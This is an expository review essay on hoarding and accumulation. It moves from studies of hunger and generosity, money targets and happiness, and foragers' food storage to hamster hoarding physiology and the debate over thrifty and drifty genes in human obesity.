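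If the desire for money grew out of the desire for food, hunger should make people hold on to money more tightly. Barbara Briers and colleagues tested this idea in three experiments, published in 2006 as *Hungry for Money*. In the first, participants who had gone four hours without food were less likely to donate to charity than those who had eaten. In the second, nobody had gone without food, but participants in a room that smelled of baked brownies offered less money than the others in a game that tested generosity.

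The third experiment tested the reverse effect, whether imagining a larger sum of money makes people eat more. The Association for Psychological Science's *Hunger for Money* reports that participants imagined winning either 25,000 euros or 25 euros in a lottery, then took part in what they thought was a taste test of M&M's. Those who had imagined the larger prize ate more, unless they were watching their weight. The article gives no sample sizes.

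People who give away less money do not necessarily want to accumulate it, and hunger may not reliably make people less generous. In four later studies with 795 people in total, hunger had no significant effect on how willing people were to share or cooperate, even when they were dividing food.

The wider evidence suggests that hunger directs effort towards food in particular. In *A meta-analysis of blood glucose effects on human decision making*, Orquin and Kurzban combined 42 studies and found that people with low blood glucose were willing to pay more and work harder for food, but less willing to pay or work for anything else. Low blood glucose usually accompanies hunger, but they are not the same thing.

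Hunger also makes people less patient. Skrynka and Vincent (2019), in *Hunger increases delay discounting of food and non-food rewards*, found that hungry people more strongly preferred a smaller amount of food now to a larger amount later. The effect on other rewards was about a quarter as large. Impatience lowers a person's savings target, so on this evidence hunger should slightly reduce saving.

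*Hunger promotes acquisition of nonfood objects*, by Xu, Schwarz and Wyer, points the other way. It reports five studies in which hungry people took more things they could not eat, such as binder clips, although they did not like them any better. The starving men in Minnesota similarly bought knick-knacks. But one of the studies only compared people entering a campus café with people leaving it, 77 in all, and taking a few more free binder clips is very different from building up wealth.

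The evidence that money worries make people eat more is also mixed. Briers and Laporte, in *A wallet full of calories*, report five experiments in which people who were dissatisfied with their finances wanted more calories. *Dealing with Too Little* found that an experience of scarcity had no overall effect on snacking. Research on the psychology of scarcity has generally replicated poorly. Collins, in *Replicating scarcity*, describes a project that repeated 20 studies with about 2.5 times as many participants as the originals. Only four gave a significant result, and six had effects in the opposite direction.

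### How much money people say they want

Carroll ends his paper by suggesting that most people would save as the rich do if they had as much money. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, give some reason to doubt this. They asked 7,860 people how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". Paul Bain writes in *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, an article for the British research centre CUSP, that the options ran from $10,000 to $100 billion, an amount that would have made them the richest person in the world.

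Fewer than a quarter chose $100 billion. According to Cosmos' *Who wants to be a billionaire?*, in 86% of the countries most people chose $10 million or less, and in some countries the typical ideal was as little as $1 million. Nobody had to work for the extra money or put off spending to get it, so if people simply preferred more to less, they should all have chosen the maximum.

Some people may have given modest answers to avoid seeming greedy. Culture may also have affected the answers. Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* suggests that unlimited wants were more common in countries that are more collectivist and more accepting of inequality, although China was an exception. But $10 million is not an especially modest answer, since it provides $300,000 a year at 3% interest.

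A more serious objection is that wants may grow with income. Someone who now thinks $10 million would be enough might want $50 million after getting it. Bain writes that economists responded to the survey with this argument, citing work by Richard Easterlin and colleagues on American data from 1975 to 1991. In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno reanalyse the data, which cover 11,865 people, and argue that the earlier conclusion rested on highly selective parts of the dataset.

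A single survey cannot show whether a person's target rises with wealth, because it records the target at only one level of wealth. The best test would be to ask the same people repeatedly as they got richer. The emergency buffer that American households wanted in the 1990s barely changed as they grew richer, so at least one kind of target seems to be stable.

Carroll may be right only about the rich. A person who would stop accumulating at $10 million rarely becomes a billionaire, so the very rich may come largely from the minority who would not stop. Most people could then have limited wants even if people with unlimited wants own a large share of all wealth.

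### Income and happiness

In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that happiness rose with income up to about $60,000 to $90,000 a year and then levelled off, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). If more money does stop making people happier at some point, accumulating beyond it would look like a mistake.

Matthew Killingsworth found no such plateau in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year* (2021). He collected 1.7 million reports from 33,391 employed American adults on how they felt at moments during their daily lives. Their wellbeing rose in a straight line with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $75,000 as below it.

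Killingsworth and Kahneman then re-examined the question together in a paper published in 2023. They found a plateau only among the least happy people. In Nautilus' *Does more money make us happier?*, Killingsworth says happiness kept rising with income for the other 80 to 85%.

In 2024 he extended the comparison to the very wealthy, and found that millionaires and billionaires were significantly happier than people earning more than $500,000 a year. There was little earlier evidence on such people. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues describe a 1985 study of 49 people from the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans, who were somewhat happier than average earners from the same areas. The 2024 comparison is broader, but it uses a large general sample and two separate groups of very wealthy people, as Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires?* explains, so some of the gap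 may come from differences in who took part.

These are also correlations, and happier people may earn more. Even if income causes all of the difference, a logarithmic relationship does not mean people should accumulate without limit. If happiness is b × ln(income), one more dollar adds b/income, so it adds a tenth as much at $500,000 as at $50,000. If earning each extra dollar also takes away a fixed amount of happiness k, through lost leisure for example, the best income is b/k, even though more money by itself would always add some happiness.

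### Foragers who store little

People in some societies store almost nothing. In 1982 the anthropologist James Woodburn, who worked with the Hadza of Tanzania, distinguished "immediate-return" foragers, who eat most food within days of getting it, from "delayed-return" societies, whose members work for food or property they will use much later. The Hadza move camp often, so they have to carry whatever they own. They also expect successful hunters to share.

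Sharing makes storing less worthwhile, much as theft does for birds. If everyone in a camp may ask for some of the dried meat, the person who dried it does the work but has no better claim to it than anyone else. Sharing also provides some of the insurance that a store would, since a hunter can eat from someone else's catch after a bad week.

Other foragers stored food on a large scale. Peoples of the Pacific Northwest coast of North America dried salmon from the annual runs and lived on it through the winter. They had permanent villages, hereditary ranks and slaves. Alain Testart argued, also in 1982, that storing a seasonal food, more than farming, separates unequal societies from egalitarian ones. Stored food ties people to one place, and someone can own it, defend it and withhold it from others.

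The comparison does not show whether storage, settled life or inequality came first, because rich fishing grounds could lead to all three. The Hadza can also find some food all year, so they need stores less than people who face a northern winter. But the comparison does show that uncertainty about food does not always make people accumulate. To accumulate, people also need food that keeps and a secure claim to it.

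### What money changes

Little of the saving described here seems to come from a bodily need. Hunger makes people want food more and most other things less, and the rich people in Carroll's surveys were not short of food. The saving may come from a habit instead. Hsee and colleagues speculate that overearning is left over from a time when people could hardly gather more than they needed. A forager who kept gathering until tired would have needed no other limit, because food rots and is heavy to carry, so he would rarely have ended up with too much.

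Money removes those limits. The main drawback of saving it is giving up spending, which matters less and less to someone who already buys nearly everything they want.

Money also makes people easy to compare, which could keep them accumulating even if everyone had a target. Suppose two rivals each want 10% more than the other. The first has $1 million, so the second builds up $1.1 million, and the first then needs $1.21 million. After 25 steps, the leader has more than $10 million. Neither wants unlimited wealth, and each would stop if the other did, but no pair of fortunes satisfies them both. People can also compete with food, as Northwest Coast chiefs did by giving away their stores at feasts, but there was a limit to how much their guests could eat.

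## Hamsters that refill the larder instead of eating more, 1994 to the present

Hamsters are useful for studying how a bodily need affects hoarding because they eat and hoard the same food. People who save money are a poorer guide because most of them are not hungry. A hungry hamster that finds a pile of seeds can eat them or carry them away in its cheek pouches, and researchers can measure how much it eats and how much it hoards.

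### Seeking food and eating it

The animal behaviourist Wallace Craig coined the terms "appetitive" and "consummatory" in 1918, as Keen-Rhinehart, Dailey and Bartness recount in *Physiological mechanisms for food-hoarding motivation in animals*. Appetitive behaviour, such as gathering food, is flexible, because a hamster may have to run, climb or dig to reach the food. Consummatory behaviour, such as chewing and swallowing, is more reflexive.

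*Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* describes rats whose brainstems had been surgically disconnected from their forebrains. The rats could not seek food for themselves, but they still regulated how much they swallowed when an experimenter put food in their mouths.

According to the same review, eating is an imperfect measure of how much an animal wants food, because the gut can only handle so much at a time. A hamster can still carry food home when its stomach is full.

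### A burrow with a running wheel

In 1994, Timothy Bartness and his colleague Clein developed a simulated burrow for studying hoarding in Siberian hamsters. Bartness's laboratory later combined it with an older device that made rodents run for their food, according to Johnson's *Fat-Pad Specific Effects of Lipectomy on Appetitive and Consummatory Ingestive Behaviors* (2006).

Dailey (2007), in *Neuropeptide Y-Mediated Control of Appetitive and Consummatory Ingestive Behaviors in Siberian Hamsters*, describes an enclosure made of two connected cages. The upper cage holds a water bottle and a running wheel. A winding tube about 1.5 metres long leads down to the burrow, a dark cage with nesting material. Every ten turns of the wheel release a 75-milligram pellet, which the hamster can eat, leave where it is or carry down to the burrow.

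Two control groups get free food, one with a working wheel and the other with a locked one, so the researchers can distinguish the effect of working for food from the effect of exercise. Hamsters hoard more when they have to run a little for each pellet, but their hoarding returns to the usual level when they have to run a lot.

### Hoarding after a fast

After a fast, Siberian hamsters run for more pellets and take many more home, but they eat little more than usual. In Syrian hamsters, food deprivation increases hoarding 10- to 100-fold, as Schneider, Benton and colleagues (2017) report in *RFamide-related Peptide-3 and the Trade-off between Reproductive and Ingestive Behavior*. Hamsters get through the shortage by using less energy and burning body fat.

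Wood (1996), in *Caloric density affects food hoarding and intake by Siberian hamsters*, reports that hamsters increase their hoarding in proportion to the weight they have lost, as Fantino and Cabanac's rats did. Dailey withheld food for 56 hours because fasts of 12 to 24 hours had barely increased hoarding. Captive Siberian hamsters are almost 50% fat, compared with about 25% in the wild, so they probably still have plenty of fat after two days without food, and they seem to respond to the weight loss itself.

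In many of Dailey's comparisons, fasted hamsters ate more than hamsters that had not fasted, though hoarding rose more than eating did. Percentages can exaggerate the gap between the two increases, because a well-fed hamster hoards little to begin with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hamster normally eats 40 pellets and hoards 5, and that after a fast it eats 10 more and hoards 30 more. Eating has risen by 25% and hoarding by 600%, although the increase in hoarding is only three times as large in pellets.

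*Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* compares people to hamsters, on the grounds that people do not usually overeat after going without food but do buy more groceries the longer they have gone without eating. The starved men in Minnesota overate for weeks, which does not fit this description. The shopping studies concern much shorter periods without food, and a hungry shopper may be planning a bigger dinner.

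### Whether the hoard itself matters

If hamsters hoard only to replace lost fat, the amount of food already in the burrow should make no difference, whereas hamsters that regulate the hoard itself should respond to how much energy it contains. For example, if an experimenter dilutes the food to half its energy content, a hamster that keeps 100 pellets would need 200 to store the same amount of energy.

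Wood tested this by changing the hamsters' diet. The hamsters hoarded more when their pellets contained 25% less energy, and more still when they contained 50% less. They hoarded less on a richer, high-fat diet, and more again when the ordinary pellets returned. They adjusted in the right direction, but not precisely.

The result is hard to interpret because the hamsters also got heavier on the rich diet. They may have hoarded less because they had more fat, regardless of the energy content of the hoard. The larder experiment by Phillips and colleagues avoids this problem because their golden (Syrian) hamsters responded to the size of the hoard without any change in weight. John Garretson and Bartness also reported that hoarding changes in response to the size of the hoard, in a 2014 paper listed by Grantome, a database of research grants. These results are better evidence that a hamster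 responds to its larder as well as to its body.

Surgery can test the effect of body fat on hoarding more directly than fasting can. Wood and Bartness (1997), in *Partial lipectomy, but not PVN lesions, increases food hoarding by Siberian hamsters*, removed some of the animals' fat. The hamsters hoarded more at first, then returned to their earlier level as their remaining fat pads grew, even though the pads replaced only part of the missing fat. A controller that responds in proportion to missing fat should have kept hoarding slightly raised.

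A later paper, *Fat pad-specific effects of lipectomy on foraging, food hoarding, and food intake*, compared fat losses of different sizes. The researchers removed about 1 gram of fat from near the testes, about 2 grams from under the skin around the groin, or both. Over 12 weeks, hoarding did not increase in proportion to the amount of fat removed. Among hamsters that had to run for their food, those that lost only the gram near the testes increased their hoarding most. If hoarding depended on total fat, the hamsters that lost 3 grams should have hoarded the most.

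Johnson suggests that the body may monitor fat that is important for reproduction instead of total fat. Alternatively, something other than fat loss may cause the proportional response to fasting. A fast also empties the gut and changes several hormones, and a longer fast does more of both. The amount of fat lost would then predict hoarding after a fast without causing it.

It is also uncertain whether surplus fat reduces hoarding. Wood and Bartness made hamsters fatter by damaging the paraventricular nucleus, a cluster of neurons in the hypothalamus, and the hamsters did not hoard less. But hamsters with this damage also failed to hoard more after losing fat, so the operation had probably stopped body fat from affecting hoarding. The hamsters on the rich diet are better evidence that a fatter animal hoards less, although their richer pellets complicate the result.

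Schneider and colleagues doubt that hamsters regulate their body weight or food intake at all. They argue that an animal must keep enough fuel available to its cells, and that its eating and body fat must vary, sometimes drastically, to make this possible. Too little glucose in the blood quickly harms the brain, but an animal can carry extra fat for months without immediate danger. This difference explains why mechanisms that respond to shortage are more reliable than those that prevent fat from accumulating. It does not rule out feedback from the stores, since hamsters respond when fat is removed or their larders are altered.

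### Ghrelin

The stomach hormone ghrelin rises when a hamster goes without food. Keen-Rhinehart and Bartness injected hamsters with enough ghrelin to match blood levels after a 48-hour fast. The hamsters ate slightly more at first, then hoarded far more for a long time.

Even when ghrelin acts directly on the brain, it increases hoarding for longer than it increases eating. Georgia State University's *Alex Thomas Talks the Talk* (2015) summarises an experiment in which infusing ghrelin into the third ventricle of hamsters' brains increased eating between two and four hours later, but increased hoarding through the fourth day.

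Researchers disagree about whether ghrelin is necessary for hoarding after a fast. In the same series of experiments, a drug that blocks ghrelin's receptor in the brain prevented the increases in foraging, hoarding and eating that follow food deprivation, but only for up to four hours. The talk's summary concludes that activating the receptor is "both necessary and sufficient". However, Brett Teubner and Bartness reported in 2013 that a compound that inhibits ghrelin prevented the effects of injected ghrelin but not those of food deprivation. Ghrelin is evidently enough to increase hoarding, and it probably contributes to the early response to a fast, but other signals can sustain hoarding without it.

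### Neuropeptide Y and its receptors

Neuropeptide Y carries some of this hunger signal within the brain. Dailey injected 0.176, 0.352 or 0.704 nanomoles of it into either the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus or the nearby perifornical area, then measured the hamsters' behaviour for 24 hours. After a single injection at either site, hamsters could hoard as much in an hour as they normally hoarded in a day.

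| Site of injection | Foraging | Hoarding | Eating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraventricular nucleus | 25–50% lower | 200–800% higher | 200–300% higher at first |
| Perifornical area | 50–400% higher at later times | 200–800% higher | 25–600% higher |

Neuropeptide Y injected into the paraventricular nucleus did not increase how much the hamsters ate over 24 hours, but they were still hoarding more between 4 and 24 hours after the injection. The hamsters that ran for their food also earned fewer pellets but took more of them home. At this site, neuropeptide Y therefore increased hoarding without increasing the day's total eating or foraging. Injections into the perifornical area increased hoarding, eating and foraging, so the effects there differed mainly in size.

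Hoarding and eating also depend partly on different receptors. When researchers injected drugs into the third ventricle, one that activates the Y1 receptor increased hoarding and one that activates the Y5 receptor increased eating. This is some of the strongest evidence that the two behaviours are controlled separately, because a limit on how much a hamster can eat would not explain why the Y5 drug increased eating.

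Blocking the Y1 receptor affected both hoarding and eating. Dailey and Bartness (2009), in *Appetitive and consummatory ingestive behaviors*, found that injecting a Y1 blocker into either site reduced hoarding after a fast. In the first hour, it could prevent almost all of the increase. Dailey's fuller results show that the blocker also reduced eating in several groups with free food. In the paraventricular nucleus, however, it increased eating among hamsters that had to run for their pellets.

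In *Arcuate nucleus destruction does not block food deprivation-induced increases in food foraging*, Dailey and Bartness (2010) used a toxin that targets cells that respond to neuropeptide Y to damage the arcuate nucleus of hamsters, where most of the brain's neuropeptide Y neurons are. The damage weakened the effect of injected neuropeptide Y on eating but not on hoarding, and the hamsters still foraged and hoarded more after a fast. Some other route, such as the neuropeptide Y neurons in the brainstem, must be able to carry the signal.

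### Agouti-related protein, leptin and cholecystokinin

The same arcuate neurons often make agouti-related protein, which also stimulates appetite. Diane Day and Bartness reported in 2004 that the protein increased hoarding but not eating in Siberian hamsters. *Neuroendocrine regulation of appetitive ingestive behavior* describes the increase in hoarding as long-lasting and any increase in eating as minimal at most.

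Teubner and colleagues injected the protein together with neuropeptide Y. Eating increased within an hour, but hoarding did not increase until 4 to 14 hours after the injection. The central amygdala and the subzona incerta were active during the later hoarding but not during the early eating. The two peptides together also increased hoarding at doses too small for either to have an effect alone.

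Leptin reduced the extra hoarding caused by a fast or by ghrelin, whether researchers delivered it to the brain or to the rest of the body. Fat could therefore restrain hoarding through leptin, as Kennedy's theory would predict. But this effect in hungry hamsters does not show that a rise in leptin would stop a well-fed hamster from hoarding.

Teubner and Bartness reported in 2010 that injections of one form of cholecystokinin, a gut hormone that helps end meals, briefly reduced foraging, hoarding and eating. Food in the gut may therefore briefly interrupt hoarding, even though hoarding can continue long after the extra eating has stopped.

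*Functional effects of endocannabinoid signaling on ingestive behavior in Siberian Hamsters* reports on a drug that blocks CB1 receptors, which the active ingredient of cannabis acts on. Five days of the drug reduced eating in hamsters kept on a long-day light cycle but did not affect hoarding.

Eating and hoarding can change in opposite directions. In an unpublished experiment, Keen-Rhinehart and colleagues limited pregnant hamsters to the amount they had eaten before pregnancy, which prevented them from hoarding. The mothers' male offspring ate more than usual but hoarded less.

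A single energy signal can thus increase both eating and hoarding, and satisfying the need to eat does not necessarily stop the hoarding. The injection experiments cannot show whether hoarding would continue indefinitely, because every hoard started from nothing and had at most a day to grow. Dailey emptied the hamsters' cheek pouches and put the animals in clean burrows before each injection.

### Voles and mice

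After going without food, male Brandt's voles, small rodents of the Asian grasslands, either ate more or hoarded more, depending on their surroundings (*Increased Feeding and Food Hoarding following Food Deprivation*). Both behaviours activated neurons that make dopamine, which is involved in reward, and neurons that make orexin, a peptide involved in appetite and wakefulness. This is consistent with the two behaviours sharing an energy signal, but it does not show that these neurons cause either one.

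Hoarding may also be rewarding in itself. In Mongolian gerbils, hoarding increased the activity of dopamine-producing cells in the brain's reward system. Miller and Postman suspected something similar in rats. An animal that finds carrying food rewarding could keep doing it even when it doesn't need a larger store, although its interest might still fade as the store grows.

*The Individual Division of Food Hoarding in Autumn Brandt's Voles (Lasiopodomys brandtii)* (2024) examines how voles that live together divide the hoarding, and notes that some animals store nothing and live by stealing from others. A vole that hoards little may therefore have as much to eat as one that hoards a lot.

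Laboratory mice, unlike hamsters, typically eat more after a fast. They can also hoard, and *Assessing hoarding in mice* describes a simple test in which researchers weigh the food that a mouse carries into its home cage from outside. Nikray and colleagues found that their mice differed greatly on such a test. The hamster's response is therefore one of several ways rodents deal with a shortage.

### How the extra hoarding ends

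Schneider and colleagues tested what happens to hoarding when a shortage ends. They gave female Syrian hamsters 75% of their usual food for 4, 8 or 12 days. Two other groups had 12 days of restriction, then 4 or 8 days of unlimited food, and a control group was never short of food. In the tests, a tunnel led from each hamster's home cage to a junction, with food in one direction and a male in the other. The hamsters had 90 minutes to explore, eat and carry food home.

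Hoarding rose with the length of the restriction, was highest after 12 days, and fell gradually over the 8 days of free food. The hamsters did not eat significantly more, either during the 90 minutes or over the whole day. The longest restriction was 12 days, so hoarding might have kept rising if the shortage had lasted longer.

The decline took days, so a full stomach cannot explain it. The hamsters may have hoarded less because they were regaining lost fat or because they now had plenty of food at home. The same ambiguity arose when Stamm kept a pile of pellets in his rats' cages. The researchers also had to kill the hamsters to examine their brains, so each stage of the curve comes from different animals.

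In those brains, the activity of cells that make a peptide called RFRP-3 rose and fell with hoarding. Infusing the peptide into the brains of well-fed hamsters caused a small but significant increase in hoarding. RFRP-3 may therefore contribute to the response without accounting for most of it.

The infusion also made the females less interested in males. Wild Syrian hamsters spend only about 90 minutes a day outside their burrows, so gathering food leaves less time to find a mate. This limits how much a hamster can store even if nothing about its larder or its body slows it down. But the hamsters in the experiment had the same 90 minutes throughout, and their hoarding still declined once the shortage was over.

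## The thrifty gene hypothesis and its rivals, from 1962 to the genetic tests

The hamsters' extra hoarding faded within days once food was plentiful again. But some people who have had plenty of food all their lives go on gaining fat for decades. An old and still popular explanation is that the human body stores fat for famines that no longer come.

### Neel's explanation of diabetes

In 1962 the geneticist James Neel tried to explain diabetes, not obesity. Diabetes runs in families and does a lot of harm, so natural selection should have made the genes behind it rare, yet they are common. In *The "Thrifty Genotype" in 1998*, Neel (1999) recalls proposing that people prone to diabetes had a "quick insulin trigger". This would have helped hunter-gatherers who alternated between feasts and shortages by reducing the glucose they lost through their kidneys. In rich countries, he thought, constant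 overeating would raise insulin so much that the body produced substances to oppose it, leading to diabetes.

Other laboratories found those substances only in rare cases, and Neel accepted that his original mechanism had failed. Researchers kept the general idea and extended it to obesity, arguing that "thrifty" genes for storing fat save lives during famine but do harm when food remains plentiful.

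Neel later came to believe that the very high rate of diabetes among the Pima of Arizona mainly reflects lifestyle, not a special inherited weakness. Studies comparing them with the Pima of northern Mexico, who separated from them 700 to 1,000 years ago, convinced him of this. By 1999 he called the feast-or-famine version of his hypothesis "overly simplistic" and wrote that the term "thrifty genotype" had served its purpose. He still believed that the genes had once been useful, but he now thought that many ordinary genes were involved, and that they had worked well together for millennia until diet and physical activity changed.

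### How much selection could famine cause?

The biologist John Speakman has argued against the thrifty gene hypothesis since the 2000s, partly because thrifty genes may have had too little time to spread. Hunter-gatherers usually have a more secure food supply than subsistence farmers, who depend on a few crops. If famine became a regular danger only with farming, about 10,000 years ago, these genes have had only 400 to 600 generations to become common.

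Wu and Xu (2023), in *Understanding the contemporary high obesity rate from an evolutionary genetic perspective*, set out his calculation, which uses a formula by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane. It applies to a dominant gene, which has its full effect in anyone who inherits a single copy. Let p be the gene's frequency and k the advantage in survival or fertility that it gives. Each generation, p rises by about

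k × p × (1 − p)².

If k is 0.001, carriers go from 1% of the population to 99% in about 16,500 generations. Humans and their ancestors have had at least 70,000 generations in the past 2 million years. If famines had favoured thrifty genes all that time, nearly everyone should carry them, and nearly everyone should be obese now that food is plentiful. But even in the United States, fewer than 40% of people are obese. If selection began with farming, the same gene would have spread from 1% of people to only about 2%.

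A gene would need an advantage of about 3% per generation to reach almost everyone in 600 generations. Catastrophic famines came only about every 150 years, or once in five to seven generations, so each would have had to give carriers an advantage of 15 to 21%. But such famines killed 5 to 12% of the population. While carriers were still rare, their advantage could hardly have exceeded the death rate, even if every victim lacked the gene.

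The pattern of famine deaths also fits the hypothesis poorly. Famine mainly killed children under 5, who were rarely fat, and people over 40, most of whom had already had their children. According to Speakman and Elmquist, the survivors were those who could get the remaining food, and there is no evidence that they were fatter than those who died.

The arithmetic is less decisive than it looks, because the required advantage depends on how common the gene is supposed to have become. Wu and Xu give the 3% figure for a rise to only 30%, but by Haldane's formula a rise to 30% requires an advantage of less than 1% per generation, or roughly 3 to 5% per famine. That is still large given who died, but it no longer exceeds the death rate.

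The claim that everyone should be obese also assumes that thrifty genes had no drawback in the past. Neel suggested in 1962 that an insulin trigger that was too quick might be as harmful as one that was too slow. He compared the gene to the sickle-cell gene, which protects people with one copy against malaria but makes people with two copies ill. Suppose people without the thrifty gene leave a fraction s fewer descendants than people with one copy, and people with two copies leave a fraction t fewer. The gene's frequency then settles at s/(s + t) and stays there however many generations pass. If s is 1% and t is 3%, that frequency is 25%.

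The nutrition researcher Andrew Prentice replied to Speakman that famine prevents births as well as causing deaths. In Cumberland and Westmorland, in northern England, fertility fell by 48% in the famine of 1597 and by 69% in that of 1623. In the Gambia, births are lowest each year nine months after the hungry season. If births fall more among thinner women, selection acts every year and on people of reproductive age. Speakman answered that births rebound above normal after a famine, and that a sudden shortage of energy lowers fertility whether or not a woman has fat to spare. The birth figures don't show who is right, because they don't compare fat and thin women in the same famine.

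Higginson and colleagues object to counting famine deaths at all, because in their model the risk of starving shapes fat reserves even though few animals starve. This argument defends an old adaptation well, but it helps much less if thrifty genes spread only after farming began, because a new gene can spread only if its carriers actually survive or reproduce better.

The amount of fat some people carry is another difficulty for the thrifty gene hypothesis. Hadza men carry enough to live for about three weeks without food, and Hadza women enough for six. A severely obese patient fasted for 382 days under medical supervision. Speakman and Elmquist know of no disease or seasonal shortage that would require such a large reserve. Thrifty genes could explain a reserve of several weeks, but a year's supply needs another explanation.

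### Limits that drifted apart

Speakman's alternative is that the genes behind obesity were never useful. He named this the "drifty gene" hypothesis in *Thrifty genes for obesity, an attractive but flawed idea* (2008). It builds on the idea that the body has two intervention points and does little to regulate fat between them. In his account, the lower point keeps people from running out of fat, especially during illness, when appetite often disappears. The upper point once kept them light enough to escape predators.

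The early human relatives that lived in Africa 3 to 4 million years ago were small, at about 25 to 35 kilograms, and shared the land with many large predators. About 2 million years ago, *Homo erectus* was bigger, lived in groups and had tools and eventually fire, while many of the predators were dying out. A mutation that raised someone's upper intervention point no longer put them in much danger from predators, so such mutations could accumulate by chance, a process called genetic drift. People ended up with different upper points, but the difference hardly showed until food became abundant.

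Unlike the simplest version of the thrifty gene hypothesis, Speakman's drift hypothesis explains why many people stay lean. Speakman calculated how body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, should vary after 2 million years of drift. The result resembled the modern distribution but included too many people with a BMI above 40. The resemblance is only weak support for the hypothesis, because the result changed considerably with the assumed number of genes and the strength of each gene's effect.

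### Two thresholds that move together

Higginson and colleagues found a different reason for having two thresholds. An animal that has to cross dangerous open ground between its refuge and its food should not make the trip for every mouthful. Its best strategy is to keep feeding until its reserves reach an upper threshold, then stay in the refuge until they fall to a lower one. Between the thresholds, two animals of the same weight may therefore be doing opposite things, one gaining weight and the other losing it. Across the population, behavior can look unrelated to weight even though every animal is following the best strategy.

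An animal can starve or be eaten at any level of fat, so both thresholds depend on both dangers. In one version of the model, the researchers cut every risk from predators to a hundredth. Both thresholds rose but stayed about the same distance apart. The whole population became fatter, without the long tail of very fat individuals that human populations have. The researchers then let both thresholds drift in Speakman's genetic calculation, and its predictions no longer matched human BMIs.

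Speakman and Elmquist reply that the link between the thresholds comes from the model's assumptions, and that the two thresholds can vary independently. This is plausible if the body uses a different signal for each. Leptin seems to be important at the lower threshold but perhaps not at the upper one, so a mutation could weaken the response to excess fat without changing the response to a shortage.

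The model also describes a different situation from Speakman's. It shows the best thresholds for a given level of danger, and therefore where natural selection would move them, whereas the genetic drift Speakman describes happens when selection is too weak to move them. The result undermines the claim that safety from predators would make only the upper threshold adapt, but it does not rule out random damage to that threshold. But for such damage to accumulate, excess fat must have done almost no harm for 2 million years. Higginson and colleagues doubt this, because fatter people might also have hunted less well or had more trouble competing for mates.

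Their model also implies that selection against excess fat is usually weak, so mutations that impair the upper limit could persist even when predators are present. This gives Speakman's hypothesis some unintended support, but it also makes the disappearance of predators less important to the hypothesis.

Speakman has a separate argument for a wide unregulated zone, which is that the dangers of too little and too much fat nearly cancel out over a broad range. In a formula he published in 2018, the risk of dying at fatness F is

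a·exp(−bF) + c·exp(gF),

where the first term represents disease and the second predation. Wu and Xu plot it with two sets of values. In both, the best level of fat is about 5 units. With one set, carrying 10 units raises the risk of dying by 72%, but with the other it raises it by only 11%. Nobody has measured which is closer to the truth. Even the flatter curve has a single lowest point, so it makes loose regulation less harmful without making two intervention points better than one.

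### Looking for selection in the genome

In 2005, *Insights from the developing world* still described thrifty genes as "little more than a nebulous concept". Large genetic studies soon gave researchers specific variants to test, by comparing the DNA of many people to find variants that are more common in heavier people. Other researchers then check whether natural selection has favoured those variants. A variant that spreads quickly carries a long stretch of neighbouring DNA with it, because reshuffling has had little time to break the stretch up. The variant that lets many adults digest milk shows this pattern clearly.

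Most genetic variants linked to weight show no signs of selection. In 2009, Southam and colleagues examined 30 variants linked to obesity or type 2 diabetes. Two passed a common threshold for recent selection, about as many as expected by chance. In 2016, Wang and Speakman applied seven tests to 115 variants linked to BMI and found signs of selection at nine, five of which were associated with lower weight. Speakman and Elmquist, who count the results slightly differently, report that a random set of variants unrelated to obesity showed signs of selection at a similar number.

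This is strong evidence against the rapid spread of a few powerful thrifty genes, but weaker evidence against selection for fat storage in general. Hundreds of variants affect weight, most only slightly, so selection could have changed the frequency of each too little for these tests to detect. The studies also rely on differences between people, so they would miss a thrifty gene that everybody has.

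Wu and Xu identify one solid candidate, a variant that affects a small regulatory molecule called miR-128-1. The variant lies in a stretch of DNA with strong signs of selection. People with the European version tend to have more body fat, and experiments in mice link the molecule to energy use. But the same stretch contains the gene for digesting milk, a more obvious reason for the selection, and the fat-storing variant may have spread only because it was next to that gene.

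A gene variant found in Samoa once looked like better evidence for thrifty genes. In American Samoa, Nauru and the Cook Islands, more than 63% of people are obese, and some researchers suggested that only fat travellers had survived the long voyages to settle the Pacific. Speakman and Elmquist dismiss this explanation, because settlers usually took ample provisions to islands that others had already explored. In 2016, however, Minster and colleagues found a variant of the gene *CREBRF* that was strongly associated with a higher BMI in Samoans. It is rare elsewhere, but its frequency in Samoa is 0.259, so about 45% of people there carry at least one copy. They suggested that selection had favoured it, and Castillo, Orlando and Garver listed it among the evidence for thrifty genes in *Gene-nutrient interactions and susceptibility to human obesity* (2017).

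But the variant lowers the risk of type 2 diabetes, the disease that Neel wanted to explain. According to Speakman and Elmquist, later work suggests that this may be because the variant increases fat-free mass instead of fat, which BMI does not distinguish. The variant's frequency does not prove selection either, because if a few founders of a small island population happened to carry it, it could have become common as their descendants multiplied.

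A third hypothesis attributes differences in obesity to climate. *The Impact of Early Human Migration on Brown Adipose Tissue Evolution* (Sellayah, 2018) proposes that people whose ancestors lived in cold places inherited more active brown fat, which burns energy to produce heat. One set of genetic variants that increases this heat production occurs in 63% of Europeans and 6.5% of Africans. On this view, some people gain weight easily because they burn less energy as heat, not because they have a stronger drive to store it. The main objection is that the variants most clearly linked to obesity act largely in the brain and have little to do with brown fat.

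These hypotheses are not mutually exclusive. According to a 2024 review, *Integrating the Thrifty Genotype and Evolutionary Mismatch Hypotheses*, it is unresolved whether Neel's idea is useful for understanding modern health.

### What happens when people eat too much

Overfeeding experiments are a more direct test of whether the body limits its fat. In *The unidentified hormonal defense against weight gain*, Lund, Lund and colleagues (2020) report that when experimenters pump food into animals' stomachs, the animals voluntarily eat less, and stop eating altogether if the tube supplies enough. Afterwards they continue to eat little until their weight is back to normal, and two rhesus monkeys ate nothing for up to 35 days.

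People differ in how easily they gain weight when overfed. When Ethan Sims overfed inmates of Vermont State Prison for ten weeks, only a few gained weight easily. Claude Bouchard and colleagues gave pairs of identical twins an extra 1,000 kilocalories on most days for 100 days, about 84,000 in total. Castillo and colleagues report that weight gain varied at least three times as much between pairs as within them, so genes strongly influence the response.

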